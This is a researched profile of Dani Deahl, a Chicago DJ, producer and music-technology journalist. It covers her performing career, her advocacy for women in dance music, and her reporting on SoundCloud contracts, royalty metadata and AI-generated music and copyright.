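# Dani Deahl: DJ, producer and music-technology reporter at The Verge

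## Work as a Chicago DJ, producer and advocate for women in dance music

Dani Deahl is a DJ, music producer and journalist from Chicago. She began DJing as a teenager, later released her own dance tracks, and wrote for music magazines and her own blog. She then led music technology coverage at the technology news site The Verge, where her work included early coverage of AI-generated music. Later she joined the music company BandLab Technologies, and in January 2026 she became a policy executive at its parent, Caldecott Music Group. She has also held elected posts in the Chicago chapter of the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys.

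Nearly everything published about Deahl's music career comes from Deahl herself, through her website, interviews, or promotional profiles. This is normal for a working DJ, and there is little reason to doubt basic facts such as labels and cities, but the superlatives call for more caution.

### First gigs and first contracts

Deahl came to dance music through raves. She told Magnetic Magazine (2012) that she went to her first one at sixteen, after years as an outcast at school, and found a group of people she could call her own. They happened to listen to house, the steady four-beat dance music that Chicago DJs developed in the 1980s. Her first gig came at sixteen too, in an abandoned hunting lodge, according to Digital DJ Pool's *Dani Deahl Interview*. Her hands shook so badly that she could not beatmatch, which means adjusting the speed of one record until its beats line up with those of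 another. The crowd knew it was her first show and cheered her on. (In one telling she started the record again and got it right; in another the next song on that side simply began.)

Chicago clubs let DJs under 21 perform professionally, which helped Deahl. According to a promotional biography on DJaneTop, she held her first residencies, or regular slots at one venue, in high school, but the biography names no club. For 2012, Magnetic Magazine lists residencies at Porn & Chicken in Chicago and Segredo in Madison, Wisconsin. Deahl estimated her gigs and nights out that year at around 100.

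She was also signing contracts at eighteen, but she said in Your EDM's *Aspire to Inspire 065* that she was too young to understand them or know how to enforce them, and that some of her early tracks never came out. She later found one that did, an old house track on Halo's label, in a San Francisco record shop while she was in town for a gig.

In dance music, the producer composes, arranges and records a track, usually on a computer. That work creates a composition (the melody, harmony and any words, which someone else could perform) and a master recording (the finished recording of the song). The two can have different owners. A label releases and promotes recordings, and its contract with the artist settles who owns the master and how they divide the income. A royalty is a payment owed to a rights holder when someone uses the recording or the composition.

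If an eighteen-year-old signs over a master for half of its earnings after costs, and those earnings come to $1,000, the label owes her $500. She may also be owed royalties for the composition, unless she signed those away too. But she has to know the record exists before she can claim the money. Your EDM does not say what Deahl was owed for the San Francisco record, or whether she had known about its release. An artist gives up less in a distribution deal, in which a company puts recordings on streaming services for a share of the income and the artist can often keep the masters.

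### Releases and stages

Deahl produced her best-known early release, "Poppin' Bottles", with vocals by Whiskey Pete. Red Stick Recordings, a sub-label of the New York house label Strictly Rhythm, released it. Magnetic Magazine wrote that it "ranked high on the Billboard chart", and DJaneTop also credits her with a charting track, but neither names the chart or gives a position. Billboard publishes dozens of charts, some covering a narrow genre or format, so the track could have been a broad hit or a modest one. Magnetic Magazine also reported that "Diplo Hates You", her track with Oh Snap!!, stood at number 25 on the electro chart of Beatport, an online shop for dance music.

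Deahl started with tribal house, a drum-heavy style, and took live hand drummers on tour with her. By 2012 she was playing a harder mix of electro and house, and by the middle of the decade she had moved to trap, which borrows the heavy, broken-up drum patterns of Southern hip-hop. "Control Myself", with Gazzo and Crywolf, came out on the Dutch label Flamingo. *Ladies On Deck*, a 2015 profile from Your EDM, also lists releases on Monstercat and Armada within the previous year. The claim that she released music on Dim Mak and Cr2 comes from the biography on her own site and promotional texts that share its wording. Her sound is now close to her early style again, and the biography describes house sets with soul and disco in them.

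Deahl also made remixes, including one of Cybersutra's "I Believe." The remix is a new recording built on someone else's song, and the owner of the new recording need not own any of the composition.

Accounts differ on Deahl's appearances at Lollapalooza, the big summer festival in Chicago. Deahl writes that she has played it but gives no year. DJaneTop and She Is The Music's *About Dani Deahl* both report that she played it three times. Your EDM reports that she headlined it in 2011, but Deahl's own biography doesn't claim this, so "played" is the more reliable description. She also lists the Electric Daisy Carnival (EDC) among the festivals she has played, yet in Buttonow's *Front and Center*, an interview from her years at The Verge, she named EDC Las Vegas as the place she still wished to perform. EDC runs in several cities, so both can be true.

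Her biography also lists the Spring Awakening festival, a show at Wrigley Field with Fall Out Boy, and her own radio show in Spain and the Canary Islands. It says she has "headlined with or been direct support for" Deadmau5, Diplo, Steve Aoki and others, but doesn't specify which of them she headlined with and which she supported.

### Writing and broadcasting before The Verge

Deahl began working in media soon after she started releasing music. In 2006 she became producer and co-host of Red Bar Radio, a podcast that also aired on broadcast radio. She wrote for URB, an American magazine covering dance music and hip-hop, and became editor of its house music section. She told Digital DJ Pool that she got into journalism after a magazine, probably URB, ran a profile of her. She edited the profile herself, and the staff liked the result enough to offer her freelance work. She also wrote for Time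 Out, BPM and Red Bull's magazine Chinashop, and interviewed David Guetta, Tiga and Paul Oakenfold.

Her blog, DSquared, ran from 2009 to 2015. It offered free downloads of new tracks, with the artists' approval, and a detailed review of each. DJaneTop reports that it had between 60,000 and 80,000 visitors a month and five staff writers, figures that presumably came from Deahl. She turned down advertising money to keep control over the choice of music, according to a Billboard article of August 2015 that survives as DJane Mag's *DJ Dani Deahl announces to "BillBoard" about 'Show Me Your Kitties Tour*. She Is The Music credits her with being the first to pick out The Chainsmokers, Dillon Francis and Flosstradamus, among others, but no other profile repeats this claim, and it is close to impossible to check. Through the blog, she spent six years dealing with artists who wanted their music heard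 and had to decide what to give away.

Deahl then held editorial positions at NYLON and DJ Mag. She gives no dates for either, but she held the DJ Mag post by January 2016. Winter Music Conference's speaker biography, *Dani Deahl*, gives her DJ Mag title as editor at large for North America.

### "Women, STEM and EDM"

Deahl had been asking other people about women in dance music for some time before she made her own argument. In July 2012, she interviewed the Australian sisters who perform as NERVO and asked whether female electronic artists still struggled to be taken seriously (Deahl, 2012). They felt that people took them seriously, but called DJing "definitely male dominated" and doubted that women would outnumber men in their generation.

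Deahl gave the TEDx talk late in 2014, at an independently organised event licensed by TED, and the video went online the following January. She had 48 hours' notice according to the Billboard article, or "a few days" by her own later account. Its title combines STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) with EDM (electronic dance music). Dance Music Northwest reported two figures from the talk, that men produce 91 percent of dance music and that women make up 5 to 10 percent of performers. Most of the talk was about explanations for this gap.

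Raver Rafting (2015) gave the fullest account of the argument, in which Deahl responded to three common claims about why there are so few women in dance music. The first was that women lack role models. Deahl searched Google for "female DJ", immediately found a profile of ten respected ones, and concluded that a lack of role models could not be the reason. The second was that dance music has no sexism. Deahl disputed this from her own experience, saying that people had touched her inappropriately in the DJ booth and accused her of sleeping with promoters to get gigs. The third was that women are not interested in technical subjects. She answered that DJing and production are technical work, and that social pressure shapes who takes an interest in them.

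She argued in her conclusion that if women in the field think of themselves as separate and unequal, "we're fulfilling a prophecy of being marginalized and overlooked". Her advice was to stay curious, keep asking and put up with refusals.

The talk is weakest on role models, which seem to matter more than it suggested. A search for "female DJ" finds women for someone who already thinks to look, but a girl who has never seen a woman DJ may not. Deahl's own history also suggests that role models matter. Your EDM describes how much it meant to her, when she was starting out, to have Superjane, a Chicago collective of women DJs, to look up to. Yet Podfriend's list of topics for Herstand's podcast episode *Sexual Harassment, Sexism and Life as a Female DJ*, recorded while she was at The Verge, includes growing up in Chicago and realizing there were few role models. Perhaps she saw more of them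 than most people did, but still not many.

Deahl's reply on technical interest has better support from other sources. In a doctoral thesis on the lived experience of women DJs, Stapleton (2024) summarises earlier research as finding that the scene excludes women through misogyny and the masculinisation of technology. If people treat the equipment as men's, that exclusion partly causes any difference in interest, which is roughly what Deahl argued.

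Her statements about her own experience are harder to reconcile. She told Raver Rafting that she had not met roadblocks because of her gender, and that she took up the subject because other people kept raising it. But in the talk she described the harassment mentioned above, and she told Digital DJ Pool about a male artist who refused to believe she had produced her own song even after she opened the project files in which she had built it. She also met opposition when she tried to book shows. The most likely explanation is that Chicago treated her well at the start and the wider industry did so less reliably, since Digital DJ Pool reports that she only later saw her local scene as an exception. This does not fully resolve the contradiction.

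Reactions to the talk were mostly warm. Listeners wrote to say it had led them to start making music, and EDM Sauce's *Women, STEM, and EDM* praised it for focusing on causes, whereas other discussions had ended up labelling artists "female DJs". One Reddit user dismissed the material on stereotypes and toy aisles. Deahl answered that feminism "is not a bad thing" and that she was "pro everyone", though in the Digital DJ Pool interview she called herself an "equalist" rather than a feminist.

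She also taught, and helped write the DJ curriculum for Girls Rock, a non-profit camp in Chicago where girls under ten learn to set up and use CDJs, the digital players found in most clubs. Her emphasis shifted over time. In the Buttonow interview she still told young women to ask for what they want, because "if you don't ask, the answer is no". But she also described a recent festival bill with more than 40 acts and no women, and said the people in power should be the ones to fix representation.

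### The self-booked tour

In 2015 Deahl was still relying on persistence. She found it hard to get booked, partly, she thought, because she was a woman. Most touring DJs have a booking agent, who finds dates and negotiates fees for a commission, and the dates usually depend on promoters, who put on the shows and bear the loss if nobody comes. Deahl told Billboard that she was tired of waiting for somebody else to run her career.

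Deahl arranged the *Show Me Your Kitties* tour herself to support her track "SMYK". The title turned a crude heckle into a request for pictures of cats, which fans sent in. She approached venues directly, and she and a small team handled the booking, publicity and ticketing. Ticket buyers could add a donation to Big Cat Rescue, a sanctuary charity. She wanted small parties with fans, which also made financial sense because small rooms cost less to fill and lose less money if a show fails.

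In August 2015, Billboard announced that Deahl planned a tour of 30 stops, from Los Angeles to Cincinnati. A count made after the tour would be better evidence of how many she played. She appears to have toured without a booking agent and done most of the promoting herself, with some local help. She told Digital DJ Pool about staying with a promoter in Orlando.

### Net.Werk

Five years later, Deahl was choosing the acts for a livestream called Net.Werk. The pandemic had closed venues in March 2020, and festivals had moved to live video. On 27 March, the producer UNIIQU3 complained on Twitter that even the virtual festivals booked only men. OUT FRONT Magazine's *net.werk Sets Out to Dismantle Male Bias in Music* (2020) traced Net.Werk to that post. Deahl took the idea to Bandsintown, a concert-listing service with a channel on the streaming site Twitch, and Twitter agreed to carry the stream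 too. She told DJ Times (2020) that "the whole thing came together in a week."

The festival ran for twelve hours on 16 April 2020. Fourteen acts played in turn, most for 50 minutes, among them Mija, UNIIQU3, WHIPPED CREAM and Krewella, and Deahl played a set herself. The bill favoured women and artists who were queer, non-binary or of colour, though Deahl preferred to call it a strong line-up that "just *happened* to include" them. Donations went to the COVID relief fund of MusiCares, a charity for music professionals. Pollstar's *Bandsintown Books Eclectic Slate Of DJs For Livestreaming net.werk Festival* named Deahl as host, but DJ Times and OUT FRONT Magazine both named the artist Cray as host and Deahl as curator, which fits the rest of the evidence better.

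It is unclear how many people watched. BroadwayWorld's *Bandsintown LIVE This Week* reports 725,000 viewers, but that figure is for Bandsintown's channel over the three weeks before the festival. Deahl writes that Net.Werk "consistently outperformed competing Twitch festivals", but gives no numbers. She also lists Michael Brun and GG Magree among its acts. Neither was on the April bill, so there may have been a later edition.

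Deahl stayed on Twitch after the festival. By October 2020, according to Festival Insider's *DJs Not DJing* (2020), she was giving free advice every Wednesday on demos, the unreleased tracks producers send to labels hoping for a contract.

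## Reporting on streaming services, song credits and music-making tools

Deahl was writing for The Verge by July 2017, when she and Casey Newton published a long feature on the streaming service SoundCloud. She had left by March 2021, when, according to her website, she spoke at the SXSW festival about a product from her next employer, the music software company Output. Her biographies don't include the exact dates she joined or left The Verge.

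She does not appear to have held an editor's title at The Verge. A 2019 Verge podcast listing, *Dani Deahl on how streaming and sampling is changing the music industry*, calls her a "music reporter", and Ari's Take, a music business podcast, introduced her as "the music and technology writer". Later descriptions give her a larger role. Her own site says she "developed" the coverage, and Music Business Worldwide's *Dani Deahl named Head of Communications & Creator Insights at BandLab Technologies* says she "led" it. That may be fair, since a technology site's only music writer effectively leads its music coverage. But her biographies from before she joined Output list editorial posts only at NYLON and DJ Mag.

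### SoundCloud and its artists

SoundCloud, founded in 2007, let anyone upload audio when hosting music online was expensive, and many DJs built their followings there. *How SoundCloud's broken business model drove artists away*, a 2017 feature in The Verge, described how the company lost them. One cause was spam. From December 2012, artists could "repost" their own tracks every few days to push them back to the top of their followers' feeds, and SoundCloud set no limit on reposts until 2015.

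The other cause was copyright. Much of the audio on the site consisted of DJ sets, mashups and unofficial remixes, built from recordings the uploaders did not own. Record labels pressed SoundCloud to act, and once it had signed deals with them it enforced its automatic detection system much more strictly. The system also flagged artists for uploading their own songs. Deahl was one of them, and the article disclosed that SoundCloud had issued her a copyright strike three years earlier for a song she produced. (Deahl and Newton did not say who owned the master recording, so the strike may or may not have been a mistake.)

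Few of the artists interviewed for the feature earned much from SoundCloud. Jai Wolf had almost a million plays on the free upload of one song and 24,000 on the version that paid. The producer Salva deleted an account with 144,000 followers, complaining of "25 million plays, and zero dollars". SoundCloud declined to comment, so the feature relies mostly on artists and their managers. SoundCloud's programme for paying artists directly was invitation-only at the time.

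In October 2018 SoundCloud opened that programme, SoundCloud Premier, to the public. A DJ called Sweeps gave The Verge the contract, and on 26 October Deahl and Nilay Patel, the site's editor-in-chief, published *SoundCloud's new artist contract is a raw deal for musicians* (2018). They also obtained the licence for Spotify's trial of direct uploads, known inside the company as DRCT Beta, which was useful for comparison. SoundCloud replaced its contract three days after the article appeared.

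| Issue | SoundCloud, original | SoundCloud, revised | Spotify's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to sue | Artist gives it up, even for past infringement | Waiver removed | No waiver |
| Arbitration | Mandatory | Removed | Not required |
| Payment | On a schedule SoundCloud chooses; it may hold back sums under $100 | Monthly accounting, no minimum | Monthly |
| Time to challenge a statement | Six months | Two years | Two years |
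| Notice of new terms | None promised | Two weeks, by email | Not reported |

The waiver was the harshest term. An artist who signed and then discovered that SoundCloud had been using their recordings illegally for years could not have sued for the royalties. SoundCloud's spokesperson told The Verge that the clause applied only during the deal, but the contract listed it among the terms that survived termination. Lita Rosario, a lawyer for musicians, thought the language "much too broad" and expected someone to challenge it in court.

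SoundCloud first responded that it paid a fixed 55 percent of net revenue every month. Your EDM reported that Deahl called parts of this statement "completely false" because the contract allowed the company to change the programme whenever it liked. After the revision, Music Business Worldwide's *SoundCloud amends 'outdated' Premier contract following criticism* reported SoundCloud's explanation that the waiver was left over from the invitation-only version and that the new text did not change how Premier already operated. Even if this was true, the contract artists had been signing allowed much worse terms than those SoundCloud said it applied.

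Deahl now writes that SoundCloud rewrote the entire contract "to address every criticism within 48 hours", which is a little generous. The Fader's *SoundCloud rewrites self-monetization contract after outcry* (2018) dates her report to Friday 26 October and the change to the following Monday. The Verge's *SoundCloud pulls controversial contract terms after Verge report* (2018) also noted that the new version still did not explain how payment varied between free and paying listeners, or between countries. But the company did drop or rewrite every major term she and Patel had criticised, and this is the clearest case of her reporting changing how a company treated musicians.

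### The musician owed $40,000

In May 2019 Deahl reported on how musicians can lose money through problems with metadata, even without a harsh contract. Music metadata is the information attached to a released song, such as its title, writers, publisher and label, which companies use to identify and pay the right people. *Metadata is the biggest little problem plaguing the music industry* (Deahl, 2019) began with a musician on a major independent label who had missed up to $40,000 in royalties for 70 songs, going back at least six years. The musician spoke anonymously for fear of repercussions.

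The loss averages at most about $570 a song, or $95 a song per year. Such a small sum is easy to overlook on a royalty statement, which may be partly why nobody caught it sooner.

Ideally, the artist or producer writes down a song's credits when it is finished and sends them to the label, distributor and publishers to check. The credits then have to reach the streaming services and the collection societies, such as ASCAP and BMI, which pay musicians for public performances. Each keeps its own database with its own fields and rules. Jeff Becker, a lawyer, gave the example of a credit for a "Pro Tools engineer" (Pro Tools is recording software) reaching a database with no field for it. The people running the database can change the credit, but Becker said they typically ignore it. Embedding the credits in the audio file would keep everything together, but distributors generally ask artists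 to remove them because they can cause upload problems.

People also enter the wrong information to begin with, misspelling names or leaving out a producer who worked on the track briefly. These mistakes become more likely as more people share a song. Capitol Records owns the recording of Katy Perry's "Firework", but five songwriters with five different publishers own parts of the composition. Niclas Molinder, who founded a metadata company, told Deahl that the average hit of 2016 had more than four songwriters and six publishers. One writer can enter everything correctly and still go unpaid if the others' entries don't match.

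A glitch between two databases removed many of the anonymous musician's credits. To collect the royalties, someone had to notice the missing credits, correct them in every affected database, and file a claim before the companies' time limits ran out. With 70 songs in only four databases, that could mean checking 280 entries. Nobody noticed in time, and the companies declined to pay him.

No one was required to verify credits before a song's release, and the industry had not agreed on who should be responsible. Artists and labels were in a hurry to get songs out, and collaborators often settled who had done what only afterwards. Incentives probably matter too, since a missing credit costs the musician money but costs the company holding the database very little. Many musicians also don't know what to check, including one Grammy-nominated artist who told Deahl, "I wouldn't even know where to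 look".

Streaming made all of this harder. Vickie Nauman, a music technology consultant, compared 100,000 physical albums a year with 25,000 songs uploaded every day. At ten songs an album, that is an increase from about one million songs a year to about nine million.

Deahl's sources proposed several ways to improve song credits. The most ambitious was a single global database, but the industry's repeated attempts to build one had failed over funding, governance and companies' reluctance to share information. Others wanted distributors to teach artists about metadata, or streaming services to display more credits so that people had a reason to get them right. Still others wanted musicians to write down credits while making the song. The app Splits lets collaborators agree on their shares on a phone, and Creator Credits stores names inside the Pro Tools file.

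Most of these would not have helped the musician Deahl opens with, because his credits seem to have existed before the glitch removed them. He needed either databases with consistent records or more time to fix the problem.

The article is better on how the system fails than on how much money is lost. Deahl reported that "billions" had gone unpaid by some estimates, and that as much as 25 percent of royalty payments never reached publishers or went to the wrong party, but she named no source for either figure. Many of the people she quoted worked for companies that sell metadata or royalty services. They know the subject well but have a commercial reason to describe the problem as large.

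PBS, the American public broadcaster, recommended the piece to television producers as a lesson for their own industry. Deahl's site claims that the piece was also cited in congressional hearings on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law on online infringement. Winter Music Conference mentions "law reviews" and "government hearings". Neither names a hearing, so the congressional citation remains unconfirmed.

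### Unmatched royalties since then

The best American figures cover only mechanical royalties, which songwriters and publishers earn when a service reproduces their composition, including by streaming it. Congress had changed how these royalties work before Deahl's article appeared, through the Music Modernization Act of 2018. Under the act, a new body, the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), collects the money from digital services under one blanket licence and looks for the people owed it. In February 2021 the MLC reported $424,384,787 in unclaimed royalties, according to Filewrapper's *US Copyright Office Issues Best Practices to Reduce Unclaimed Royalties* (2021).

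That sum has probably grown. Synchtank, a company that sells music rights software, reports that the MLC has paid out more than $2 billion since 2021 but could soon hold $1 billion it cannot match to an owner. The $1 billion is an undated forecast from a vendor, so the unmatched balance in 2026 is uncertain. Payouts and unmatched royalties can both rise because more streaming generates more of each.

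The Act lets the MLC eventually distribute unclaimed money to publishers by market share, so a songwriter who never claims their money would help pay the companies with the biggest catalogues. The law requires the MLC to hold the money for at least three years, and in 2021 the US Copyright Office advised it to wait at least five from when owners could make claims. The Society of Composers & Lyricists' *Music Creator Organizations Applaud Copyright Office "Best Practices" Recommendations* welcomed the delay but warned of "a long way to go" in finding the right owners.

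*Stringing Along the Songwriter* (2025), a student note in the Southern California Law Review, credits the Act with fixing a licensing system that had nearly stopped working, but finds that it did little to raise songwriters' incomes. In August 2025 the Artist Rights Institute and the publisher Abby North urged the Copyright Office not to treat its five-year review of the MLC as a formality, according to the advocacy blog The Trichordist.

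Each recording should have a permanent code, the ISRC, but when an artist changes distributor, the new company often assigns a new one. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright's critical mess* cites research from 2025 showing that this still happens. Nobody has to submit further metadata when assigning a code, and large companies have little reason to share their data with competitors. Deahl described much the same obstacles in 2019.

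If the anonymous musician's missing money came from mechanical royalties from streaming in the US, he could now look for it in one place. He would still have to look elsewhere for performance royalties and most foreign income.

### *The Future of Music*

Deahl also hosted a video series for The Verge, *The Future of Music*, in which she visited studios, startups and musicians' homes to see how technology was changing their work. The first season began on 23 August 2018. In *Our new video series Future of Music launches this week*, Deahl named Christian Mazza as senior director and Sophie Erickson as supervising producer. Music Business Worldwide credits Deahl as both host and producer.

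The first season was mostly about tools. Oak Felder, who has produced for Kehlani and Demi Lovato, talked with her about making radio hits on phones and laptops, without needing an expensive studio. Deahl went inside a virtual reality concert by Imogen Heap. She also learned to "circuit bend" Furbies, or rewire the electronic toys to produce new sounds, with the YouTube musician Look Mum No Computer, who had made an instrument out of 44 of them. Another episode covered AI songwriting software.

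For the second season, from 20 August 2019, Deahl looked more at the business around the music. In *The Future of Music season 2 debuts August 20th*, she promised a first episode behind the scenes of the Holosphere, the DJ Eric Prydz's multistorey stage production, and later episodes with Steve Aoki and the K-pop group Monsta X. Two more covered how sampling had changed songwriting and how streaming services were reshaping the industry. According to Switched on Pop's summary of the Charli XCX episode, Deahl showed how the singer treated collaboration as more than an artistic choice and released music without following the usual major-label plan.

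Her daily reporting also mixed gadgets and business. In March 2019 she and Patel went to Winter Music Conference in Miami to host five panels with executives from companies including the sample library Splice and SoundCloud, whose contract she had covered five months earlier. The Verge also planned demonstrations of wearable music controllers and of two DJs playing together in virtual reality.

### Reporting as a working artist

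In Dynasty Podcasts' *Chicagoverse 251*, an interview about the series, Deahl described how her experience on both the artist and industry sides informed her reporting. She stressed that artists should educate themselves about business and law, advice that came from having signed contracts at eighteen that she didn't understand. In her SoundCloud reporting, she went through the contract term by term and examined how each one would affect the person signing.

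Her career probably helped with access too. A DJ supplied the first SoundCloud contract, and the DJ duo Golf Clap supplied the revised one. But it also put her close to the people she covered. While reporting on the music industry for The Verge, she was vice president of the Chicago chapter of the Recording Academy, an industry association. Her best-documented stories mostly took the musician's side against a platform, and she made little effort to hide that sympathy, though in the SoundCloud case she had the contract to support her position.

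## Reporting on AI-generated music and copyright

Deahl covered AI-generated music at length in 2018, in the second episode of her video series *The Future of Music*. AI-generated music means audio or compositions that software largely produces, with little human choice over each result. The pop songs in the episode only partly fit this definition, because a singer still made most of the choices.

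For the episode, she went to Los Angeles to visit Amper Music, whose software composed short pieces on request, and Taryn Southern, a YouTube personality who was making an album with Amper and similar tools. In *How AI-Generated Music Is Changing the Way Hits Get Made*, Deahl (2018) explained that most of these systems learn from large amounts of existing music, called training data. The software looks for patterns in chords, tempo, length and how notes relate to each other, then writes its own melodies. Some systems produce MIDI, a list of instructions for which notes to play, and others produce audio. Amper assembled audio from prerecorded samples, and users only had to pick a genre and a mood.

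Deahl tried it on her phone in the back seat of a friend's car. She chose rock and "driving", waited about a minute and got 30 seconds of music with chords and a little structure. The music wasn't fit for radio, but she thought nobody would notice it behind a YouTube video.

Amper's co-founder, Michael Hobe, told Deahl he thought of the product as "intelligence augmentation", which would spare musicians the "bullshit elements" of their work. Her examples were orchestrating for an unfamiliar instrument, adjusting the force of individual drum hits, and writer's block. Southern used Amper in much this way. She knew little music theory, and would find one beautiful chord but not the next few. For her single "Break Free", she took Amper's material, switched instruments, changed the key, and wrote and sang the vocals.

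Deahl admitted that the idea of software composing music scared her, as it did many people. But she came to hold a view close to Hobe's, and expected AI to become as ordinary as Auto-Tune and sampling. That was reasonable for a tool like Amper, though Hobe was also selling Amper. She raised jobs and copyright only as questions near the end of her article, and took up both the following spring.

### The Endel deal

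In March 2019 a press release announced that Endel had become the first algorithm to sign with a major label. Endel is a German company whose app generates soundscapes for sleep, focus or relaxation, using data such as the time and the weather. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group signs deal for records made by an algorithm* (2019) repeated the claim, but also called the arrangement a "distribution partnership".

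The second description was the right one. As Deahl (2019), in *Warner Music Signed an Algorithm to a Record Deal*, explained, Warner had made its contract with a company and had no control over the software. Endel supplied 600 short tracks on 20 albums, Warner put them on streaming services, and the two split the royalties equally. Endel received no advance and kept the master recordings. (Another copy of the article, The Verge's *Warner Music signed an algorithm to a record deal*, also uses the phrase "publishing deal", but publishing concerns compositions, and these are the terms of a distribution deal.)

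Keeping the masters mattered less to Endel than it would to a band, because Endel could always make more tracks. Its composer, Dmitry Evgrafov, said the company had made all 600 "with a click of a button", though people cut up and mastered the audio and an outside firm wrote the titles. Music Business Worldwide reported that Warner supported Techstars Music, the startup programme that had introduced the two companies. Deahl's article did not mention this connection.

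Endel had first submitted hour-long pieces, but Warner asked for short tracks. The 600 tracks were spread over 20 albums, or 30 an album. Deahl wrote that the whole set lasted "over 20" hours, so the average track ran for about two minutes. Someone who left an album on for an hour would generate about 30 plays instead of one. If a service paid $0.003 a play, that hour would earn 9 cents instead of 0.3, and Endel's half would be 4.5 cents. Streaming services mostly share out a pool of money according to plays, so much of the gain would come from other artists.

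Spotify later acted against a similar practice. In November 2023 it announced that recordings of noise, such as rain or static, would have to last at least two minutes to earn royalties, and that it would try to pay less for them. Endel's average track would only just have met that minimum, though Spotify might not have counted it as noise.

### "They're all... fine"

By then Deahl had tried almost every AI music tool she could find, including Google's Magenta Studio and a test version of Sony's Flow Machines. "They're all... fine," she wrote, adding that none came close to replacing a Beyoncé hit on the radio. She still thought that what had happened to ambient music would happen to other genres, and that other labels would "soon follow" Warner.

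Her verdict on the tools was fair for 2019 but no longer holds. Harris (2025) reported in *When AI Took the Top Spot* that "Walk My Walk" by the AI act Breaking Rust spent a second week at number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart in November 2025. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few people still buy downloads. Fightful put the sales needed for number one at roughly 3,000 a week.

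"Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, is a better test. It reached number 58 on the Hot 100, Billboard's main singles chart, which counts streaming and radio as well as sales. That is short of a Beyoncé hit, but much closer than anything Deahl tried. Flexin and his producer denied that AI had generated the song. For *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026), however, Stereogum ran it through a detector from Treblo, an AI music software company, and the result was "Very likely Treblo". A Treblo co-founder also said that someone "appears to have used our model".

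She was right about other genres. Country and synth-pop have had AI hits, and Science Friday's *AI music breaking onto charts* counts the R&B act Xania Monet among the first AI chart entries. The labels took longer than "soon" suggests. Endel's agreement with Universal, for collaborations with the label's artists, came in May 2023, according to the American Musicological Society's *Welcome to the Sound Wellness Revolution*. AI acts have since begun getting their own record deals, KQED's *AI-Generated Music Is Here. How Are Artists Adapting?* reports.

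Deahl also expected software to cut the cost of production to zero, and it seems nearly to have done so, judging by the number of uploads. The Verge reported that the streaming service Deezer receives almost 75,000 AI-generated songs a day, about 44 percent of its uploads. Yet these songs account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, partly because Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations. The software company Kapwing estimated that the ten biggest AI acts have earned about $6.1 million on Spotify and YouTube, according to Paste's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million* (2026).

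She did not foresee how hard the industry would push back. In July 2026 the three major labels proposed that charts accept a song only if a human had mainly created it, any AI tool had a licence, and nobody had manipulated its streams (ArtistDirect, *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music*, 2026). Leading independent labels also backed common rules (Houghton, *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards*, 2026). Australia's music industry then decided to bar wholly AI-generated tracks from its charts (Rock 102, *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*, 2026). In November, the streaming service Tidal banned such tracks altogether and said it would delete about 27 million (Resnikoff, *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music*, 2026). Warner is one of the three major labels behind the chart proposal, and its 600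 Endel tracks would probably fail the test of human creation.

### The "fake artists" on Spotify

One passage of the Endel article has aged badly. In 2017 critics accused Spotify of filling its mood playlists with "fake" artists. Deahl called this "a nonstory" because the names were aliases for real musicians, many of them composers who sold their recordings to library music companies.

The journalist Liz Pelly later described an internal Spotify programme called Perfect Fit Content in "The Ghosts in the Machine" (Harper's Magazine, January 2025). Production companies supplied background music on terms cheaper for Spotify, and staff placed it on playlists. By 2023, Pelly reported, this music made up nearly all of more than 150 playlists. One was "Deep Focus", which Deahl had given as an example of the type.

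Spotify said in a statement reported by Michigan Public (2025) that such content makes up "a very small portion" of the music on its platform. It also said that rights holders license all of it on varying terms, and that artists may use pseudonyms. This doesn't answer Pelly's main point, because a tiny share of a catalogue of many millions of songs could still fill several hundred playlists.

Deahl was right that real people made the music. But the dispute was also about whether Spotify was steering listeners towards recordings that cost it less, and the fact that those people used aliases didn't settle that. She seems to have partly recognised this, since she went on to write that the affair had started a debate that "rages on".

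### A system trained only on Beyoncé

On 17 April 2019, three weeks after the Endel article, Deahl published "We've been warned about AI and music for over 50 years". In it, she asked what would happen if someone trained an AI system only on Beyoncé's songs and it produced music that sounded like her. Meredith Rose, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, called this imaginary system "Botyoncé". Deahl used the example to separate several legal problems that people often treat as one.

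A developer has to copy songs into a computer before software can learn from them. Jeff Becker, the lawyer who had also helped Deahl with song metadata, thought this might infringe the owner's exclusive right to reproduce a work. Others weren't sure. At a panel The Verge hosted in Miami, someone in the audience asked about licensing a catalogue for AI training. Matt Aimonetti of the sample company Splice replied that there was currently "no need for that".

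Universal, Sony and Warner sued the AI music companies Suno and Udio in June 2024. Warner has since settled with both companies, and Universal has settled with Udio. By September 2026, Suno was training on licensed music, Boisvert (2026) reported in *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music*. Universal and Sony filed a second suit against Suno that month. In *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, Campbell (2026) described their claim that the newest models still depended indirectly on unlicensed music.

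American courts have not settled whether Suno needed permission. Suno relies on fair use, a defence that allows some unlicensed copying depending on its purpose, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. In a pre-publication report in May 2025, the US Copyright Office found that some AI training would qualify as fair use and some would not. It concluded that commercial copying on a vast scale to make competing works, especially from illegal sources, went beyond fair use, but its opinion doesn't bind the courts. The deadline for motions that could decide the first Suno case is 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), a news page that tracks AI copyright cases.

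The labels also argue in that case that Suno broke a separate law by bypassing YouTube's protection against downloading. If the court agrees, Suno could lose on that point even if the training was fair use. In Europe, Suno has already lost to the German collecting society GEMA, as Green (2026) reported in *Humans 1, AI 0*.

A licence does not guarantee that the artist gets paid. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, has sued Warner and Universal over money from their AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

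Several of Deahl's experts thought Beyoncé would be owed nothing for a new song that merely sounded like her. Edward Klaris, another lawyer, said a new song had to be compared with "one work at a time". If Botyoncé wrote a melody very close to a particular song's, the owners of that composition would have a good case.

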